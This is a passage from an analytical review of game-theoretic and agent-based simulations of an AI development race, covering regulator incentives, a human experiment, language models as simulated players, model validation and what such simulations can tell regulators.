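All of these models assume that the regulator, if there is one, does its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) drops this assumption. It simulates well-mixed populations of 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, whose members copy more successful members of their own population. Users decide whether to adopt a product, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. A regulator might not enforce them if, for example, it is a private auditor that wants to save money.

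Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of safe developers and z the share of regulators that enforce. Safety costs a developer c_P, and an enforcing regulator imposes a penalty u on an unsafe developer whose product users adopt. Being safe therefore pays if

u·x·z > c_P.

Enforcement costs a regulator c_R, plus v for each punishment. Its funding, b_R, depends on users adopting the product and not on whether it enforces anything. Its gain from enforcement is

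−c_R − x(1 − y)v,

which is always negative. Regulators stop enforcing, and developers stop being safe. Raising the penalty u does not help, because it doesn't appear in the regulator's gain. If an unsafe product is still of some use, users adopt it anyway. If it does them more harm than good, they give it up altogether.

### Paying regulators for results

Alalawi and colleagues first add a reward, b_fo, for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. The regulator's gain becomes

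−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v).

If all users adopt, with c_R = 0.5 and b_fo − v = 1.5, regulators benefit from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. With c_P = 0.5 and u = 1.5, developers benefit from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Enforcement leads developers to become safe, until too few unsafe developers remain to make enforcing worthwhile. Regulators then stop enforcing, developers become unsafe again, and the cycle repeats.

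Alalawi and colleagues describe this as a stable limit cycle, a single cycle that the population approaches from different starting points. But if all users adopt throughout, the equations give a family of cycles whose size depends on the starting shares. A temporary shock could then permanently increase an industry's swings between safe and unsafe conduct.

The second solution relies on users who know which regulators do their job and adopt a product only if a reliable one has checked it. A regulator that does not enforce therefore also loses its funding, which adds b_R·x to the gain from enforcement. With b_R = 4 and c_R = 0.5, enforcement gives a regulator a higher payoff even when every developer is safe, as long as more than an eighth of users are willing to adopt. The simulations then reach a state with trust, enforcement and safe products.

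If enforcement costs 5 and funding is only 4, a regulator loses money whenever there is nobody to catch. Conditional trust then no longer secures safe development. It can even make users worse off, because without a reliable regulator they refuse unsafe products that would still have benefited them. The result therefore supports public information about regulators only where competent inspection is affordable. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity and subsidise promising evaluators.

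*Trust or Check?* (2026) looks at users who can inspect a product's behaviour themselves and defines trust as checking less often. Developers are more likely to be trustworthy when checking is easier. If users trust completely and stop checking, developers can shift more and more of the risk onto them.

Alalawi and colleagues model two forms of regulator, but neither oversees a race. Each game contains a single developer, so an unsafe developer saves money but does not beat a rival to a prize. The model also has no hub for other developers to copy. A larger prize would make safety harder to enforce, while having a few well-connected developers might make inspection cheaper. As a next step, Alalawi and colleagues propose a different kind of network, in which regulatory blocs are loosely connected islands. Developers could then move to the most lenient island, and regulators could copy the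 rules of the most successful one.

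## Whether people and language models act like the simulated agents

The developers in the network simulations keep one strategy for a whole race and change it afterwards only by copying a neighbour. They don't react when a rival starts cutting corners halfway through, or when they are ahead or behind. The safety that hubs bring to short races depends on this behaviour, so the finding may not apply to real decision-makers who act differently.

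### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to play in pairs as companies in a technological race. Some failed a comprehension test or ran out of time, and the main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. In each round, both players chose between SAFE, which moved them one step, and UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 points more whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

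The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. The winner then risked losing everything, while a loser did not. The probability of this loss was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE.

Speed doesn't shorten this race, so total payoffs are the natural measure. For players who are always safe (AS) or always unsafe (AU), the expected totals are:

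| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

The three groups happen to fall into the three zones of the two-strategy model. At 10%, both players do best if both take risks, and risk-taking is also the better choice for each. At 60%, both would do better if both were safe, but AU is risk-dominant. AS becomes risk-dominant at about 66%, so safety should spread at 90%. Simulated imitators would therefore be almost entirely unsafe in the first two groups and almost entirely safe in the third.

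People did not behave this way. From the second round on, they played UNSAFE 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 56% at 60% and 56% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypothesis that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. A rough calculation from their test statistics rules out a fall in UNSAFE play of more than about six percentage points. Their other preregistered hypotheses concerned attitudes to risk, which they measured by having each participant choose one of six gambles before the race. These choices did not predict who played UNSAFE.

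The difference between the 10% group and the other two was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after Fernández Domingos and Han adjusted for nationality and other background characteristics and accounted for the pairing of players. In the 10% group, 69% of participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The evidence is also weaker because they added the 10% group only after seeing that the first participants did not behave as their model had predicted.

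### Reacting to the rival

After finding no support for their preregistered hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play UNSAFE after their rival did. In their fullest regression, a rival's UNSAFE move in the previous round raised the odds of playing UNSAFE by about 80% for a player who had just played SAFE and was at an average distance from the rival. If that player would otherwise have had a 50% chance of playing UNSAFE, the chance rose to 65%. In the type of regression they had preregistered, which gives every pair its own baseline, it rose only from 50% to 57%, and the effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

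*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers only limited evidence for the claim in its title. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an UNSAFE move by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first move. After a player's own UNSAFE move, the regression estimated that players who were further ahead were more likely to play UNSAFE again. In the simpler regressions that average over all histories, being ahead is associated with slightly more UNSAFE play, partly because players get ahead by being unsafe. The data are consistent with a fear of falling behind after rounds in which both players were safe, but they do not show that falling behind drives unsafe play in general.

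Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these associations came from exploratory analysis and should not be read as causal. Each move depends on everything that happened before it, so a regression cannot isolate the effect of a single move. An experiment could isolate that effect by having some participants race against a computer that plays UNSAFE in randomly chosen rounds.

### Starting unsafe and then copying

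To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. AS, AU and the conditionally safe strategy CS come from the original race game. The fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS), copies the rival's last move, as CS does, but starts with UNSAFE instead of SAFE.

Against an AS player, CAS plays UNSAFE once and SAFE from then on, so it finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, its chance of losing everything is 0.6 × 1/9, or about 7%, and its expected payoff is 103 points. AU would expect 48.6 points against the same opponent, because it takes the full 60% risk when one unsafe round is enough to win. Always playing SAFE is therefore never an equilibrium in the four-strategy game, even at a maximum risk of 90%.

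CS does well at 90% because it never wins against an AU player and so never faces a setback. It falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. Over nine rounds it collects 16.6 points from the rounds alone, while two AU players can expect 6.8 each. Coming second would not protect a real firm that was running unsafe systems.

In the reference version of the model, the selection intensity β is 2 and the mutation rate is 0.02. AU then dominates at 10%, CAS at 60% and CS at 90%, so unsafe play falls from nearly all moves in the 60% group to nearly none in the 90% group. People behaved very differently. With the mutation rate fixed at 0.05, the model fit their behaviour best when β was only 0.01. At β = 2, an agent that earns three points less than another copies it more than 99% of the time. At β = 0.01, an agent that trails by 100 points, the value of the entire prize, copies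 the other only 73% of the time.

This fit shows that strong selection, which makes a population nearly uniform, describes these people badly. It does not measure how people imitate. Participants played one race each and never saw how anyone outside their pair was doing, so they had nobody to copy. The model also has to match only three typical frequencies, all fairly close to one-half, and almost any model with enough noise will produce frequencies close to one-half.

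### What this means for the network simulations

Cimpeanu and colleagues used β = 1 on their networks, a hundred times the best-fitting value. Because the payoffs differ, the two numbers can be compared only on a common scale, such as β multiplied by what a safe developer earns against another safe one:

| Setting | β | Payoff when both are safe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, best fit | 0.01 | 59 | 0.6 |
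| Experiment, reference model | 2 | 59 | 118 |
| Network study, short race | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| Network study, long race | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

On this scale, selection in the long race is close to the best fit, but selection in the short race is more than 80 times as strong. Adding up payoffs over several rivals makes selection even stronger. The short-race results are therefore most at odds with the experiment, and they include the main finding in favour of unequal networks.

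In the earlier example, a safe hub with ten neighbours, four of them safe, earned 214.8, and an unsafe neighbour with two links earned 151.2. With β = 1, the neighbour is certain to copy the hub. With β = 0.01, it copies the hub 65% of the time, and the hub copies the neighbour 35% of the time when it makes the comparison, so a hub of this size could hardly lead its neighbours for long. A hub with 60 links, half of them to safe developers, would copy a small neighbour less than once in a million comparisons because it would still earn so much more. The benefit of the network might then depend on a few very large developers, and with a mutation rate of 0.05, even those would occasionally try a random strategy.

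The choice of strategies also matters. Cimpeanu and colleagues allowed only AS and AU, so a developer who wants to exploit a safe rival has to accept the full risk of disaster. In the short race with p_r = 0.5, an unsafe developer earns 75.6 against a safe rival. If progress is continuous, as in the payoff formula of Han and colleagues, a CAS developer would win the same prize by being unsafe in only one round in a hundred, and would earn about 100. Safe hubs would therefore be more tempting to exploit than the simulations suggest. But two CAS developers provoke each other into being unsafe throughout and earn no more than two AU developers, so the strategy loses its advantage as it spreads. Only a simulation could show which effect is stronger on a scale-free network.

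### People on networks

The two-player race leaves out the network, and no experiment has yet had people play a race of this kind on a network at this scale. The nearest evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues stated the result of their experiment in the title of their 2012 paper, *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

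*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) describes the design of such an experiment with more than 600 people at a time. On one network, 625 participants each had four neighbours on a 25 by 25 lattice with joined edges, much like the lattice in the race simulations. On the other, participants had unequal numbers of neighbours. They played repeatedly with all their neighbours, without knowing at first how many rounds there would be. On both networks, cooperation started at about 60% and settled at about 35%.

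This contradicts the simulations by Santos and Pacheco, in which scale-free networks made cooperation dominant. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) offers an explanation. Simulated players who imitate successful neighbours reach very different outcomes on different networks. When the simulated players instead followed the mixture of behaviour observed in experiments with people, cooperation was the same on very different networks and in a well-mixed population. The mixture contained some steady cooperators, some steady defectors and many "moody conditional cooperators", whose choices depend on both their neighbours' cooperation and their own choice in the previous round.

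The explanation matters for the race because a safe hub's influence depends on neighbours imitating high earners. Someone who looks at what the neighbours did, and not at what they earned, treats a hub like any other neighbour. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) also explains people's choices by learning.

However, Rand and colleagues reported in 2014 that fixed networks sustained cooperation when the benefit of cooperating, divided by its cost, exceeded the number of neighbours. This is the b/c > k rule from the theory of weak selection. The earlier null result may therefore not apply to experiments with different payoffs or fewer neighbours.

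The middle of the race's dilemma zone does not seem to meet that condition. At p_r = 0.5, a developer that plays SAFE against a safe rival gives up 24.6 and raises the rival's payoff by 49.2, a ratio of 2. Against an unsafe rival, the ratio is barely above 1. Developers in the simulated networks have four rivals on average, so the ratio would have to exceed 4. The comparison is loose, because the rule assumes that the amounts given up and gained don't depend on what the other player does. Still, it gives no reason to expect that a network alone would make people in these developers' position act more safely.

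This is all indirect evidence about firms. A volunteer decides alone, within minutes, for a few pounds, and will never meet the other players again, whereas a company decides through managers, engineers and lawyers, and can sign contracts with its competitors or be sued by its customers. A company may also study a rival's accounts far more carefully than a volunteer studies a neighbour's score, which would make it more like the simulated imitators. The games differ too, since the technology race is a prisoner's dilemma only at some levels of risk. The experiments are most useful as a warning that a network effect can be strong among simulated imitators and absent among people.

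### Language models in the race

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and researchers have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as players instead. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the two-player race of Fernández Domingos and Han, who are also co-authors of the new study. The team ran the race with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them small and cheap versions. Each model raced against a copy of itself, and a separate program kept the score.

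Over the first five rounds, the models ranged from 17% unsafe moves (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), with people at 56%. Broken down by maximum risk, five of the models compare with people and with the evolutionary model as follows:

| Share of UNSAFE moves | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, β = 2 | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
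| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5.4-nano matches people's averages quite well, but Pham and colleagues show that groups with similar averages can still behave differently. They fitted a statistical model to each group's decisions to see which facts about the race best predicted the next move. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people, at 51%, although it was unsafe less than half as often as people were. These shares are rough, since even the statistical model fitted to people predicted their moves only a little better than chance.

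Claude Opus 5 behaved unlike either people or the simulated agents. It was unsafe on nearly every decision at a maximum risk of 10% and on almost none at high risk. Its unsafe decisions averaged 33% overall, which implies that it was also safe at a maximum risk of 60%. These choices earn a pair of identical players the most points at each level. At the lowest risk, unsafe choices earn 61.2 points and safe ones 59, while at the other levels safe choices earn 59 and unsafe ones 27.2 or less. This does not prove that the model worked out which choice was best. Its opponent was always a copy that made the same choice, so the races also do not show how it would respond to a rival that made unsafe choices.

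People varied much more than any one model. When Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of all races by similarity, they found eleven common patterns. People's races covered all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Evolutionary dynamics depend on variety, and a simulation that filled an industry with copies of one model would therefore have much less of it than an experiment with the same number of people.

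Han and colleagues showed mathematically that unsafe conduct spreads more easily in larger groups in their model, but the language models did not become steadily more unsafe as the number of players rose. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16% of decisions with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe in 84% to 87%. The number of players also changes the payoffs and the length of the prompt (the text the model receives), so Pham and colleagues don't interpret these figures as an effect of group size.

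### Knowing the rules and following the race

A language model can return a valid move without understanding the game. To test for this, Pham and colleagues wrote 41 short comprehension questions and put them to a model in several wordings, which gave 685 answers. The results were very uneven:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Score the end of a race | 53% |
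| Work out the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model correctly stated that an unsafe move is worth 1.5 steps but often could not work out the two players' resulting positions, so it might not be able to tell whether it was behind when playing.

However, the model tested was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 that was not among the seven whose races Pham and colleagues compared with people's. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of what Claude Opus 5 or the Gemini models can track. Human participants had to pass a comprehension test before they could race, and 27 of them failed it. The seven models took no such test, although the paper argues that such a check should come before any interpretation of behaviour. Giving all seven the same 41 questions would take little effort and make the comparison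 much easier to interpret.

The audited model's choices also depended on how the researchers presented the game. Showing it the correct immediate consequences of each move raised its share of unsafe moves from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In another test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q and told the model different stories about the same game. The stories changed the share of unsafe moves by as much as 34 percentage points when P stood for SAFE but had no effect when Q did, a difference that no theory of races explains. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version; it correctly answered only about one in eight questions about updating the state.

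Instructions about character had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models how cautious or risk-seeking the executive they played was, on a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious level to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, taste for risk had almost no relationship with unsafe play, but this was a measured trait rather than an instruction. Researchers who give simulated firms "realistic" personalities may therefore be determining the result through the prompt.

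An agent that copies its neighbours by a formula is crude, but anyone can read the formula, change β and see what happens. With a language model, the behavioural assumptions lie in the prompt's wording and the model's training, and changing either can alter the outcome for reasons nobody can inspect. Language models are better suited to suggesting strategies that a simple model omits, such as an unsafe opening followed by restraint, than to confirming that the simple model is right.

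### Checking simulations against the world

The same difficulty affects the much wider practice of filling simulated towns, markets and parliaments with language models. Researchers often judge the results of these simulations by whether they look plausible. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg, which found that 15 of 35 such studies relied on plausibility alone. Plausibility is a poor test because language models learn from human writing and can produce a believable story about almost any outcome.

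In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated insurance against AI failures for 300 firms in 11 industries over 300 days. They used the language model Qwen3-8B to decide whether each firm would adopt AI and buy insurance. They based the losses on more than 68,000 office tasks that an AI agent carried out in a closed test environment, which is a more concrete source of risk than an assumed probability. With insurance available, 84% of firms used AI at the end, compared with 75% without it. Across three runs of each kind, insurance reduced total bankruptcies from 13 to 4, or from an average of 4.33 per run to 1.33.

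Some of the many validation tests that Yuan and colleagues report can only confirm what the program already contains. One test checked whether firms pay attention to a limited number of suppliers, and found that each firm saw exactly three of the four, which is how many the program showed it. Another found that firms reconsidered their contracts only when these expired, as the code required. A third found that firms were more willing to adopt AI when their neighbours had done so, but the firms' profiles already specified how sensitive they were to their peers. These tests are useful for finding programming errors, but they aren't evidence that real firms behave this way.

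Other tests compare the simulation with outside facts, for instance that digital firms adopt AI earlier and that larger firms adopt it more. These tests are better, though many different models could pass them. The effect of insurance has less outside support. AI adoption was higher with insurance in all three pairs of runs, and Yuan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Ghana in which rainfall insurance raised risky investment in production. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size. A standard objection to insurance is that insured firms may take less care because somebody else pays for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant, so insurance in their simulation could encourage firms to use AI without making them more careless with it. This comes close to assuming that insurance makes AI adoption safer for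 firms, which is the question they were studying.

Le and colleagues compare simulated actors with what happened. They collected 1,233 laws, rules and other policy documents, mostly about AI, and reconstructed the companies, agencies and governments involved from public records. A language model then predicted, among other things, whether a policy would help or harm each actor. Predictions were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. One model that considered all actors together scored 0.77. When a separate agent represented each actor, the score dropped to 0.65, and three rounds of discussion between the agents raised it to 0.70. Simulating the interaction made the predictions worse, but it also produced details that a single forecast lacks, such as who might ally with whom.

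Those details need checking too. In one set of runs, none of the agents' 77 coalitions joined an American actor with a Chinese one. When Le and colleagues instructed the agents to cross that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. If they had reported only the first set, readers could easily have concluded that the simulation had revealed a geopolitical barrier.

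## What the simulations can tell a regulator

A regulator might use a simulation to find out whether an outcome is possible, explain why it happens, compare policies under stated assumptions, or forecast what an industry will do. The race simulations are good at showing what is possible. They help somewhat with explanations and comparisons, but they cannot forecast.

### Possibilities, explanations, rankings and forecasts

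*Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) describes each run of an agent-based model as a "sufficiency theorem", which shows that agents who start in certain states and follow certain rules will reach certain other states after a given number of steps. One run is therefore enough to prove that an outcome is possible. On scale-free networks, many simulated developers stayed safe without regulation at levels of risk where the unsafe strategy takes over a well-mixed population. This disproves the claim that competition between imitators always drives out safety.

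To explain an outcome, a researcher has to change one part of the model and see whether the outcome changes. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided payoffs by the number of links, most of the extra safety disappeared. In the model, hubs increase safety because others copy developers with large total payoffs. It is harder to establish whether this happens in a real industry, because several models can fit the same data. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007) call this problem under-determination in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*. Suppose a survey finds that large AI companies test their systems more thoroughly than small ones. The small companies may be about to copy the large ones, as in the simulation. Or the large ones may be careful only because journalists and inspectors watch them more closely, in which case the small ones will stay careless until somebody inspects them as well.

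Ranking policies requires a model that includes all of them, and no race model does. Cimpeanu and colleagues compared regulating hubs with regulating medium-degree developers. The comparison of sanctions with rewards used a well-mixed population, and the work on subsidies used a prisoner's dilemma. A regulator with a fixed budget therefore cannot learn from these studies whether to punish, subsidise or supervise. Windrum and colleagues similarly complain that researchers in agent-based economics seldom compare how well different models explain the same phenomenon.

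Forecasting is the most demanding use of a simulation. Axtell and Farmer point out that a modeller has to set every agent's starting state so that the states are consistent with each other and add up to the measured totals. Complete data on individuals are rarely available, so the modeller has to invent plausible states. A forecast of the technology race would require knowing how careful each developer is today, who its rivals are and how much it earns from each of them. Cimpeanu and colleagues assigned the starting strategies at random, which is reasonable for exploring a model but not for predicting what a particular industry will do.

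### Checking a model against an industry

Like the creators of the original race game, Cimpeanu and colleagues use a model because data on the AI race are scarce, and they hope it can show what a policy might do. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a white paper that argues from general principles without data of its own, similarly values simulation for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction. The race simulations have produced at least one useful warning of this kind: in a long race, a single safety zealot at the largest hub can lead all developers to act safely even when they would all earn more by taking risks.

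Windrum and colleagues also describe the danger that researchers end up studying formal systems that refer only to themselves. Moss (2008), in *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, places models on a spectrum from the most theory-driven to the most evidence-driven and asks which criteria suit each end. The race models lie close to the theory-driven end. It would be unfair to reject them for failing to forecast, but a regulator should not treat their percentages as measurements.

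Axtell and Farmer distinguish several levels of empirical support for a model. At the least, the agents' rules should be plausible to people who know the field. A better model also reproduces the general patterns in aggregate data, and still better models match those data quantitatively or match records of individual behaviour. In stock markets, for example, calm and turbulent periods come in clusters and extreme price changes are fairly common, and Axtell and Farmer advise scepticism towards any market model that cannot reproduce such patterns. The network study checks its program against the algebra, but it has no equivalent test of whether its model describes AI companies.

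Agent-based models have influenced decisions in fields with better data. The NASDAQ stock exchange used one to study the effects of quoting prices in decimals before making the change, and Axtell and Farmer report that basing policy decisions on such models has become standard in epidemic control. An exchange can compare a simulated market with its own trading records, but nobody has comparable records of an AI race.

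Even without data, modellers can test how much their results depend on their assumptions. Windrum and colleagues say modellers should at least vary parameters and starting conditions and examine the differences between runs. By this standard, the network study is uneven. Cimpeanu and colleagues varied speed, risk and monitoring widely and tried both ways of updating, but they used only one selection intensity, one prize size, two race lengths and a random starting mixture.

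There are also established ways to tie a model to data. Windrum and colleagues describe three:

- In indirect calibration, researchers choose some known facts about an industry, base the agents' behaviour on evidence, and keep only the parameter values with which the model reproduces those facts.
- In the Werker–Brenner approach, named after its two proposers, researchers first use evidence to set a range for each parameter. They then discard the values whose results conflict with the data and look for what the surviving models have in common.
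- In the history-friendly approach, researchers fit the model to the recorded history of one particular industry.

All three would work best where some races have already finished. Cimpeanu and colleagues say their approach also applies to patent races, biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. Drug development looks like a good place to start because public records show which drugs regulators approved and which ones companies later withdrew. Researchers could also count each firm's rivals by finding out which firms were working on the same disease.

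It would be much harder to find out how these firms choose whom to imitate. Windrum and colleagues warn that calibration leads modellers to focus on what is easy to measure and neglect things like agents' mental models, which are usually unobservable. The benefit of hubs depends on one part of those mental models, namely whether a drug company judges rivals by total profit or by return per drug. Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, report substantial advances in validation since 2007, but better statistics cannot replace the missing observations of how firms make this choice.

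### A thousand developers or a handful

The simulated scale-free networks have 1,000 developers, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. If five such companies all compete with one another, their network is a complete graph. Each company has four rivals and none is a hub, so the network gives no protection.

A population this small is slightly worse for safety than a large well-mixed one. Developers don't compete with themselves, so a safe developer always meets one safe rival fewer than the population contains. For Z developers in a short race, the formula for fixation probabilities puts the top of the dilemma zone at

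p_r = 1 − (Z − 2) / (s·(3Z − 2)).

With s = 1.5, this is 0.78 for 1,000 developers and 0.85 for five. If the five run one race together instead of ten separate races in pairs, the risk-dominance threshold given earlier is higher still, at 0.94.

Developers in a small industry can have unequal numbers of rivals, but the hubs cannot be very large. If a DMS network stops growing at ten developers, its three founders have about five rivals each on average, compared with 56 in a network of 1,000. At p_r = 0.5, a safe hub with six rivals, half of them safe, earns 158.4. An unsafe developer with only three rivals, all safe, earns 226.8, so the hub is more likely to copy the unsafe developer than the reverse. Axtell and Farmer similarly note that the largest firm might have 100 workers in a model with 10,000 agents and 10,000 workers in a model with a million, and that the two economies can behave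 quite differently.

The hub effect may therefore apply better to industries with hundreds of firms, such as those that build applications on other companies' AI models, than to frontier AI development.

### What real links mean

Real companies compete with and copy one another, as in the simulations, but they also supply and invest in one another and form alliances. A chip maker that sells to every AI laboratory would be the largest hub in a network of supply contracts, yet it might not be in the race.

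The evidence that Cimpeanu and colleagues cite for unequal networks mostly concerns collaboration rather than rivalry. They support their claim that technology networks are highly heterogeneous with Schilling and Phelps's 2007 study of collaboration between firms and Newman's 2004 study of scientific coauthorship. But a firm with many partners may not have many rivals. A developer that wins a race deprives its neighbour of the prize, while a successful partner usually makes a firm better off. Cimpeanu and colleagues also observe that the inequality of scale-free networks resembles the distribution of wealth, but wealth is a poor indicator of who competes with whom.

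To use the results, a regulator would need to map two networks, which the simulations assume are identical. The first links companies that offer competing products to the same customers, and competition authorities already identify such companies when they examine mergers. The second links companies that learn from each other's safety practices, perhaps because they hire the same people or publish their procedures.

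The simulations also assume that links never change, which protects the influence of hubs. At p_r = 0.5, a safe hub with 60 unsafe rivals earns 108, compared with the 2,295 it would earn if it were unsafe too. A real company whose earnings fell by 95% would have to abandon most of its markets, and others would soon stop seeing it as an example to follow. The simulated hub keeps all 60 links for as long as it needs to win its neighbours over.

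### Whether an unequal industry needs less regulation

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that unequal networks reduce the need for regulation. Windrum and colleagues mention a test for such conclusions that an anonymous referee suggested to them. Researchers use the available data to rule out as many models as they can. If all the remaining models lead to the same answer to the policy question, they are good enough for that purpose, even if nobody knows which one is right.

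The conclusion fails this test. It holds when races are short, the risk is fairly high, there are many developers, and total payoffs are compared. The benefit is small or absent when payoffs are compared per race, when five developers all compete with each other, or when the risk is near the bottom of the dilemma zone. Existing data don't rule out any of these cases for AI.

Even where the network makes developers safer, a rule may still be worthwhile. If the network halves the share of unsafe developers, a rule that forces everyone to be safe prevents roughly half as many disasters as it otherwise would. A regulator should drop the rule only if its drawbacks outweigh this smaller benefit. The simulations don't measure those drawbacks, so they can show that the case for regulation is weaker, but not that it is too weak to justify a rule. Cimpeanu and colleagues accept part of this, since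 they still recommend intervention in short races.

They go further and suggest making the network more diverse as a way out of the race. A regulator might do this by changing who is linked to whom or what information developers receive, although they say these mechanisms need separate research. The evidence for this advice is thin, since without simulations of intermediate networks nobody knows whether a modest increase in inequality would help. In long races, the unequal networks also produced some extra risk-taking where safety was better for everyone. A government that followed the advice would also be helping a few companies enter many more markets than their competitors, which competition authorities normally try to prevent.

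### Regulating only the largest developers

The other policy claim is that a regulator can influence a whole industry through a few well-connected developers. This claim seems to fit recent laws that single out large AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, for example, imposes extra duties on frontier developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

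However, revenue and degree measure different things. A company that earns $10 billion from one product with a single competitor has degree one, while a start-up that sells cheap tools in eight small markets, with a different competitor in each, has degree eight. In the simulations, developers in more races generally earn more, because every race offers the same prize and the same market. But real markets differ enormously in value, so a list of the highest-earning companies could miss many of the best-connected ones.

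The reasons for regulating large developers also differ. Lawmakers have reason to start with companies that can afford to build the most powerful systems, because an accident with one of these systems could do the most damage. In the race model, all unsafe developers are equally dangerous, and the regulator chooses hubs only because others will copy them. A law for large developers can therefore make sense even if nobody copies them. If the law covers every company in a race, its success would not support the claim about hubs, because it regulates the whole race.

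Researchers could test the claim on companies that fall below the threshold. If it is right, small developers that compete with a regulated company should become more careful after the law takes effect, even though the law doesn't apply to them. Small developers without a regulated competitor should change less. Researchers would have to allow for other reasons the first group might improve, such as customers expecting the same standards from everyone. But this comparison would give more direct evidence than another simulation.

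Companies also have an incentive to avoid crossing a threshold. Paz argues that firms may split up or rebrand their systems to escape stricter categories without making the systems much safer. A simulated zealot cannot do this, so the results show what perfect compliance by hubs could achieve, and imperfect compliance would presumably achieve less.

### What a regulator would have to know

Before a regulator could apply the model, it would need to estimate at least five things:

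| Unknown | How it can change the advice | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regime | A short race may need a safety rule where a long one needs more risk-taking | Value of winning compared with sales during the race |
| Risk, p_r | With s = 1.5, a safety rule raises earnings in a short race only between 0.33 and 0.78 | Records of accidents, where similar ones have happened |
| Speed advantage, s | With p_r = 0.5, a short race needs a rule if s is 1.5 but not if it is 2.5 | Time that firms spend on precautions |
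| Network | Hubs can protect safety, but only if some developers have many more rivals than others | Lists of competing products |
| Payoff rule | Hubs protect safety if firms compare totals, but hardly at all if they compare averages | Studies of why firms adopt their rivals' practices |

The regime deserves particular attention because a wrong guess can reverse the advice. Take a well-mixed population with p_r = 0.4, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.35, and leave the prize, market and safety cost as they were in the earlier examples. Changing only the length of the race gives these payoffs per round:

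| Length of race | Everyone safe | Everyone unsafe | Strategy that spreads | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51 | 46.1 | Unsafe | Require safety |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 1.005 | 1.058 | Safe | Encourage risk-taking |

In this example, a safety rule is the better choice when only the length of the race is uncertain. If the regulator mistakes a short race for a long one, it lets developers cut corners. They earn 10% less than they could, and each has a 40% chance of losing everything. If it mistakes a long race for a short one, it requires precautions that developers would have taken anyway, and the industry misses a possible gain of 5%. Cimpeanu and colleagues similarly recommend governance when the race is short or its regime is unknown. The case for a safety rule is weaker when the risk is also uncertain, because in a short race with p_r = 0.1 the rule would cost developers about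 a quarter of their earnings.

The advice to a regulator changes twice between the two race lengths in the table. In races of up to about 9,400 rounds, safety is best for everyone, but developers don't choose it. Between about 9,400 and 18,800 rounds, developers take risks, which is the best outcome, so the regulator should leave them alone. In longer races, developers are too cautious.

*We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (2022), the modellers' article for general readers in The Next Web, says there are hundreds of AI races with different goals and advises regulators to work out how long each is likely to last. But a round in the model has no fixed duration. 9,400 rounds would take nearly 40 years if each represented a working day, and about five years if each represented a working hour.

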